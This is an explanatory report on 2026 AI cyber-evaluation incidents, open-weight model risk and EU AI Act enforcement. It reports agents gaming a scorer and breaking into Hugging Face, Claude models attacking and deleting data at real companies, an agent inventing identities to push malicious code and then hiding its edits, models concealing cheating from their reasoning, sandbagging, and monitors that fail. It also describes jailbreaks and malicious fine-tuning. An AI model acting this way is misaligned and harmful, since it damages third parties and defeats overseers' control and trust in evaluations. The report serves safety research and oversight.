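The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because the assigned vulnerability does not allow a break-in in an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check their records and reject a flag obtained by another route. They therefore looked for ways to make a false success look genuine and searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

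Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the others.

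They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune.

The number of agents is better established than their motives. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that their records covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board. But there was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the records contained commands that agents had disguised,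 although all the examples the researchers found were small tests.

### Two months of warnings

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in the shared service, and some used it to get onto the internet. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. An alert the next day led staff to the evaluation and the agents' messages, but the staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July, the service broke down under the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents got onto the internet again the next day.

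OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise the agents' messages were significant, although staff had seen the messages in June.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first and announced it on 16 July, three days after the main attack ended. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems led it to investigate. The next day, it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised. OpenAI had taken 12 days from the agents' first internet access in July to connect them with the attack. The 30-minute alerts it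 later planned for Astra would be a large improvement if they work.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped training and using the research model and models derived from it. This was separate from the two-week training pause in August.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse real attack commands with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigation from misuse. Vetted-access programmes are meant to help people in this position, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

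### Configuration, instructions and conduct

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

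All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that, in one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a domain name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges an error of this kind, in which a company name that Irregular had believed was fictional in one of its tests matched a real domain. OpenAI has disclosed that a configuration error at Irregular also gave OpenAI's models internet access during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate.

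Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools while it compared two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

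The four best-documented cases differ in how the agents got online, what their instructions permitted and what they did without being asked.

| Case | Internet access | Instructions | Conduct nobody requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents broke through | Use only the assigned vulnerability | Breaking into another company to learn about the scorer |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company; no list of permitted systems | Downloading and deleting a real company's data |
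| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Retrieve a flag; no list of permitted systems | Publishing malicious software that outsiders installed |
| AISI, worst run | Open on purpose | Solve the simulated network; no specific ban on deceiving outsiders | Using false identities to press a maintainer |

Anthropic at first treated its incidents mainly as operational failures, in which Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation after replaying the runs from various points with altered evidence. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident.

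Mythos 5, by contrast, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue with its task. Proper isolation would have prevented the harm, but Mythos 5 would still have had this tendency.

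In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The runs weren't independent, which weakens this comparison. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so unsanctioned actions in one run could lead to more in later runs.

OpenAI calls its incident an outlier that depended on impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. But impossible tasks are not rare in cyber tests. Some of AISI's prompts had errors that led agents to conclude they had to go beyond the task's scope. Anthropic has since added a test with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks. Ensuring tasks are solvable would remove one source of pressure to misbehave, but AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

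### What cheating does to a score

A week before its own incident, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of similar behaviour inside its tests. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. An automated monitor searched the records of capture-the-flag runs for attempts to cheat. All five models made such attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

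| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The differences between OpenAI's models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11–18%. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. Mythos Preview's low rate was also little help in predicting how its successor would behave with internet access.

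Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for answers. In one case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off an alert, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

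When asked what they had done, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions.

Undetected cheating inflates a capability estimate, but counting every run with cheating as a failure can make the estimate too low. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, but it cheats on 12, including six of those 50. If every cheat succeeds and nobody notices, it scores 56. If the testers count all 12 as failures, it scores 44. To find the right figure, they have to block the cheating and run those 12 tasks again.

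AISI says it reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results, and that it is not aware of any cheating that it missed in those results. Manual review takes time that outside testers may not have before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks make a benchmark score understate a model's capability, even when no model cheats. Mythos Preview produced exploits for 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 17%. If 30–40% of the tasks have no valid solution, it solved roughly 25–29% of the solvable ones.

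A score can also leave out the most dangerous thing an agent did. An agent with an impossible task could have helped to break into Hugging Face and still received no points. Flags are also weaker evidence if an agent can work out how to generate them. To learn what an attacker could do, testers need to examine the agents' actions as well as their results.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

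Apollo Research (2026) warns that safety tests could become unreliable if models recognise them. Test environments contain many clues that could help models do so. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an agent in one of its sandboxes. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the organisation's research history.

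A model that recognises an alignment evaluation may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Their statements were correct, but Mythos 5 had said the same about real systems, so such a statement is weak evidence that a model would behave well outside a test.

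Recognising the test affects a capability evaluation only if the model then behaves differently. The model might look for the answer key, which can inflate its score, or deliberately underperform, which hides its capability. In 2025, AISI ran an exercise to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. The following year, OpenAI still found such underperformance very hard to detect, even when it had told Astra to do this.

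### Internet access and safer tests

Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test without internet access may understate what a model could do for them. But internet access can inflate the result if the model finds a published solution to the exact task, which an attacker facing a new target wouldn't have. It also lets the agent reach real people and systems. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

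AISI's monitoring was also too slow. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but its general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. A system that monitored the test in real time could have intervened much sooner.

Limited internet access is a possible compromise, but OpenAI had tried this and the agents got out through its shared package service. Evaluators can also simulate the internet, as AISI later did in its test of Astra's conduct. A simulation can't harm outsiders, but it gives the model more reason to suspect that nothing is real. AISI's Zero Energy tests avoided the danger to outsiders by turning internet access off.

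After the incident, AISI announced that testers would have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default. It began building finer network controls for its simulated networks, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It also promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour and was arranging an independent review by METR. On 1 October it published an update on its completed and remaining security changes. A further analysis on 23 October examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project.

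Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by 31 August, Reuters reported. Partners must now meet security requirements before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's checks, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

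OpenAI removed the shared package service from its research environment and required a stronger type of sandbox. It also plans to review outside testers' arrangements, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run, according to CyberScoop.

Siddik argues that the test environment is part of the security boundary. He recommends that testers list the tools, credentials and network routes an agent will have, and try those routes before the run. He also recommends that they preserve the records and decide in advance who can pause the test and who must notify outsiders. Trying the routes could have revealed the open connections in Anthropic's tests. It might not have revealed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, but a clear rule for stopping a test could have ended the ExploitGym run in June.

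Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't think better security alone will prevent further incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and its training was outside the scope of their investigation, so they could establish much of what the agents did but not how training had led them to do it.

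## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be withdrawn

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using the research model that had done most of the attacking, which was possible because it had never released the model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take the model offline, ban a user or run a misuse classifier on every request. AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent.

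A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse them after publication, but anyone who has its parameters can train it to stop refusing. Retraining isn't always necessary. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that attackers can reuse a single fixed piece of text to get many different harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could publish a corrected model, but it can't change the copies people already have.

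In a safety case for an open-weight model, the developer can't rely on safeguards, so it has to show that the model is unable to cause extreme harm or that the model adds little to what attackers can already get. Testing the model as released isn't enough for either argument, because an attacker can retrain it, build a better scaffold for it and keep working on it for years.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

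OpenAI tried to estimate what an attacker could achieve with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise who can collect specialised training data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

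The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

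To find out whether the retrained model was dangerous in absolute terms, the researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. To find out whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, they compared it in biology with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It did very well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

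Retraining hardly helped in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints.

The two fields differed because much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, and the retrained one didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts. The retrained model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and training on security puzzles did little to correct these habits.

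Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts are realistic only against a target that resets after each failure, such as a downloaded program.

The cyber result is weak evidence of the worst case, because when retraining produces almost no gain, the model may have reached its limit or the testers may have used the wrong methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic and that their training data contained no real zero-day attacks. The test also reflects what attackers could do in 2025, but the parameters will remain available indefinitely. This probably mattered little for gpt-oss, because within a year attackers could download much stronger models.

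The comparison with o3 also doesn't account for OpenAI's ability to watch how people use o3 and ban those who misuse it. An open model with the same score is therefore more useful to an attacker.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

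OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own breakdown adds up to eight. The review still improved the study. For example, OpenAI added training data closer to an important biology test and published more information about refusals.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not show them to METR. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold.

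The assumptions about attackers also left out the possibility that a well-funded company would retrain the model for legitimate biology research and publish the result. People with far less money could then download a model with capabilities they could not have developed themselves.

Comparing each release only with existing open models also lets small increases accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues recognise. If each new model scores four points higher than the best one already available, its developer can reasonably call the increase small. After ten releases, however, the best score has risen by 40 points, although nobody decided that such a large increase was acceptable. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

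### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI published its first measurement of the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 individual tasks and on its simulated networks. Its main finding was that the two models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

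The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the model's cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. An earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, but that evaluation covered all kinds of ability.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. The American government estimates that it trails the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, found a larger gap using a combined index of cyber tests.

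| Evaluator | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Individual tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Individual tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber tests | About 4 months |
| American government, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | About 4 months |
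| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than AISI's headline suggests. It did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and was not a leading cyber model. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its results on individual tasks because it has fewer networks. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

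A model only a few months behind the leader can be much less capable. AISI estimated in February that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. The difference is even larger just after a sudden advance. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

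The results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show how much the answer depends on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 came out little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete that network. But its true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and on average it reached only step 17 of 32, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It also didn't gain full control of the browser component through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so through 20 on average.

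GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

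GLM-5.3 performs less well on whole operations. The Straits Times reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

In tests by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals in two simulated attacks on companies, and a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81%. DeepSeek's lower price narrows this gap for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Each attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. At those prices, one attempt with OpenAI's model would pay for at least five with DeepSeek's.

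### What Z.ai's precautions achieved

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen report. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

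Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Kumari reports that the team also altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

CAISI had found a related weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests that were openly malicious, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits for ten known flaws without stating a malicious purpose. Testing it only with openly malicious requests would have made it look much safer than it was.

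### How quickly defenders can use the time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters at the end of August. If the two models are about equally good at building exploits, restricting Mythos gave defenders a little under five months. SecureWorld's *Alert* had already argued after GLM-5.2's release that open models undermined the case for restricting Mythos. CAISI's scores suggest this was premature for exploit building, but GLM-5.3 made the argument much stronger.

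A five-month head start helps much only if defenders can repair flaws quickly. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every month, about 3% are left after five months. If repairing half takes them a year, about 75% are left. A browser maker may be close to the first case, and a hospital with old equipment closer to the second.

Defenders did find many flaws in that time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large companies with early access to Mythos. These companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. The second comparison seems fairer because the companies are probably more alike, but Anthropic still chose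 which companies got early access.

The best evidence on repair speed comes from browsers, and it indicates that attackers have the advantage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the delay between a fix appearing in a program's public code and reaching users. During this delay, an attacker can study the fix to learn what is wrong with the version people are still using.

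GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Ament and colleagues gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of research and testing. The work did not trigger any safeguards, including on Z.ai's own service.

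Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is fast for widely used software. But if fixes appear in the public code at random times and always go into the next weekly update, about 70% of them still wait more than two days to be released. Users then have to install the update, which takes longer at organisations that test updates first.

The model failed to break into Chrome despite similar spending. Its attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. The experiment measured two unusually well-maintained programs, so it can't show how long ordinary companies take to install fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster.

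### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. His evidence was that little seemed to have happened in the month after GLM-5.3's release.

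Lambert became less confident in his argument about open models and cyber risks after what some people called Black October, when researchers disclosed many critical vulnerabilities in popular software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the argument but doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly and difficult change in how companies maintain software. He also cites a report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were already under strain.

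A month with few reported attacks was never strong evidence that an open release was harmless, because spies try to stay hidden and no company can monitor attackers who run a model on their own machines. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. An open release therefore makes attacks harder both to count and to stop. The events of October are weak evidence that an open release did harm, because defenders using closed models may have found many of the flaws.

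Lambert is right that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. But criminals do that routinely, and GLM-5.3 did the part that used to require scarce expertise.

### What defenders gain from open models

Open models have advantages for defenders. A company can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to anyone, adapt it to unusual systems, and keep using it when a developer changes or withdraws its products. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer, and the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators while they were studying a real attack. Both groups would have avoided these problems if they had been running a tested open model on their own servers.

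Open models also reach defenders who would never get onto a list of selected partners. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Cost matters to these groups. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 at the developers' advertised prices, though GLM-5.2 may cost more or less to run elsewhere.

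Defenders still need people to confirm flaws and install repairs, and a small team that gets a powerful model on the same day as its attackers may find more flaws than it can fix. This is a good reason to give defenders access before publishing the parameters. Z.ai did this, but its delay was short. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month, they will repair about 29% in two weeks and need a little over three months to repair 90%.

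A developer could wait that long, but the delay would protect people only until someone else published an equally capable model. The first open release at each new level of ability therefore adds much more risk than later releases at that level, so a developer about to publish the strongest open model so far has the most reason to run a worst-case test.

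## Laws that tie evaluation to release

OpenAI chose to run a worst-case test of gpt-oss, and Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had a legal duty to evaluate them since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent duty. Several states want developers to publish information about their safety work, and the federal government tests closed models before release if their developers agree.

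### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through products built on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than extreme risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

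*EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can get this status. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the amount of computation is

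*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which puts it over the threshold.

The threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to danger. Wei and colleagues improved their attack agent by 40% in eight hours on one H100, which amounts to at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about one 300,000th of the threshold. Much of that compute went into running the agent, which may not count as training. An attack agent can therefore become much more capable while its legal status stays the same, and the Commission needs its power to designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

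The developer of a model with systemic risk has to notify the European Commission during development. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies to open-source models too.

### From Article 55 to a release decision

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

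The article does not specify how hard a developer has to test or what result is good enough. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Developers that don't follow the Code have to show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

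A developer first identifies the systemic risks. METR's template for companies, based mainly on the Code's third draft, lists cyber-offence alongside chemical, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

The developer then evaluates the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their effort must match what likely attackers could do, for example in computing budget, scaffolding, tools and further training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows less advanced methods only if they can conclusively rule out the risk.

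Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

Developers compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk. They define tiers of risk in advance and may release a model only if they judge all its systemic risks acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before release, they give the AI Office a report on their tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead.

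### A model that takes over a test network

Suppose a developer has trained a model above the threshold and given it ten attempts to take over a simulated corporate network, with 10 million tokens for each. The model succeeds three times. Before testing, the developer had decided that a success rate of 20% or more would put the model in a tier that requires strong safeguards.

The developer can't yet rely on this result. Its token budget was too small if likely attackers can afford 100 million tokens, which AISI priced at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models. The developer also has to try a better scaffold and test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Even if the success rate stays the same, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to 22–40%, which is above the developer's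 threshold. A hundred attempts at 100 million tokens each would cost about $8,500 at AISI's price.

Outside evaluators then test the model. The developer would struggle to claim the "similarly safe" exemption if the comparison model had never completed such a network.

The developer may still be able to release a model that completes the attack legally. It can add misuse classifiers, restrict the cyber functions to vetted users and assess the remaining risk again. If that risk is acceptable, the developer can send its report to the AI Office and release the model without waiting for approval. Otherwise, the Code requires the developer to reduce the risk further or hold the model back.

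Letting the developer set the tiers is the weak point. If the developer had set the threshold at 50%, the same results would not have required any extra safeguards. The AI Office can object that a threshold is too lenient, but perhaps only after customers have started using the model.

### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures from a developer that isn't meeting its obligations. The Commission can also request better safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer to fix the problem.

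The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company might accept that to release a profitable model before its competitors, so a regulator's power to withdraw the model is probably the stronger deterrent. That power is much less effective for open-weight models, which nobody can fully recall.

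### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

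On 11 September, a Commission spokesman responded to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the largest companies had answered the first questions, about their use of outside testers and their monitoring of released models, and that the AI Office was studying the replies. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had been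 filing incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. Punto Informatico was already calling the Commission's questions an investigation that month, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later.

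Regulators may not be able to use the Act to penalise the break-in at Hugging Face, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Nearly all the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act applies. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says it starts to apply when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

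The Commission has a reasonable argument for models that reach the market, because Article 55 covers risks arising from their development. For a model that nobody was going to sell, the wording favours the companies. This is a serious gap, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

### American laws and agreements

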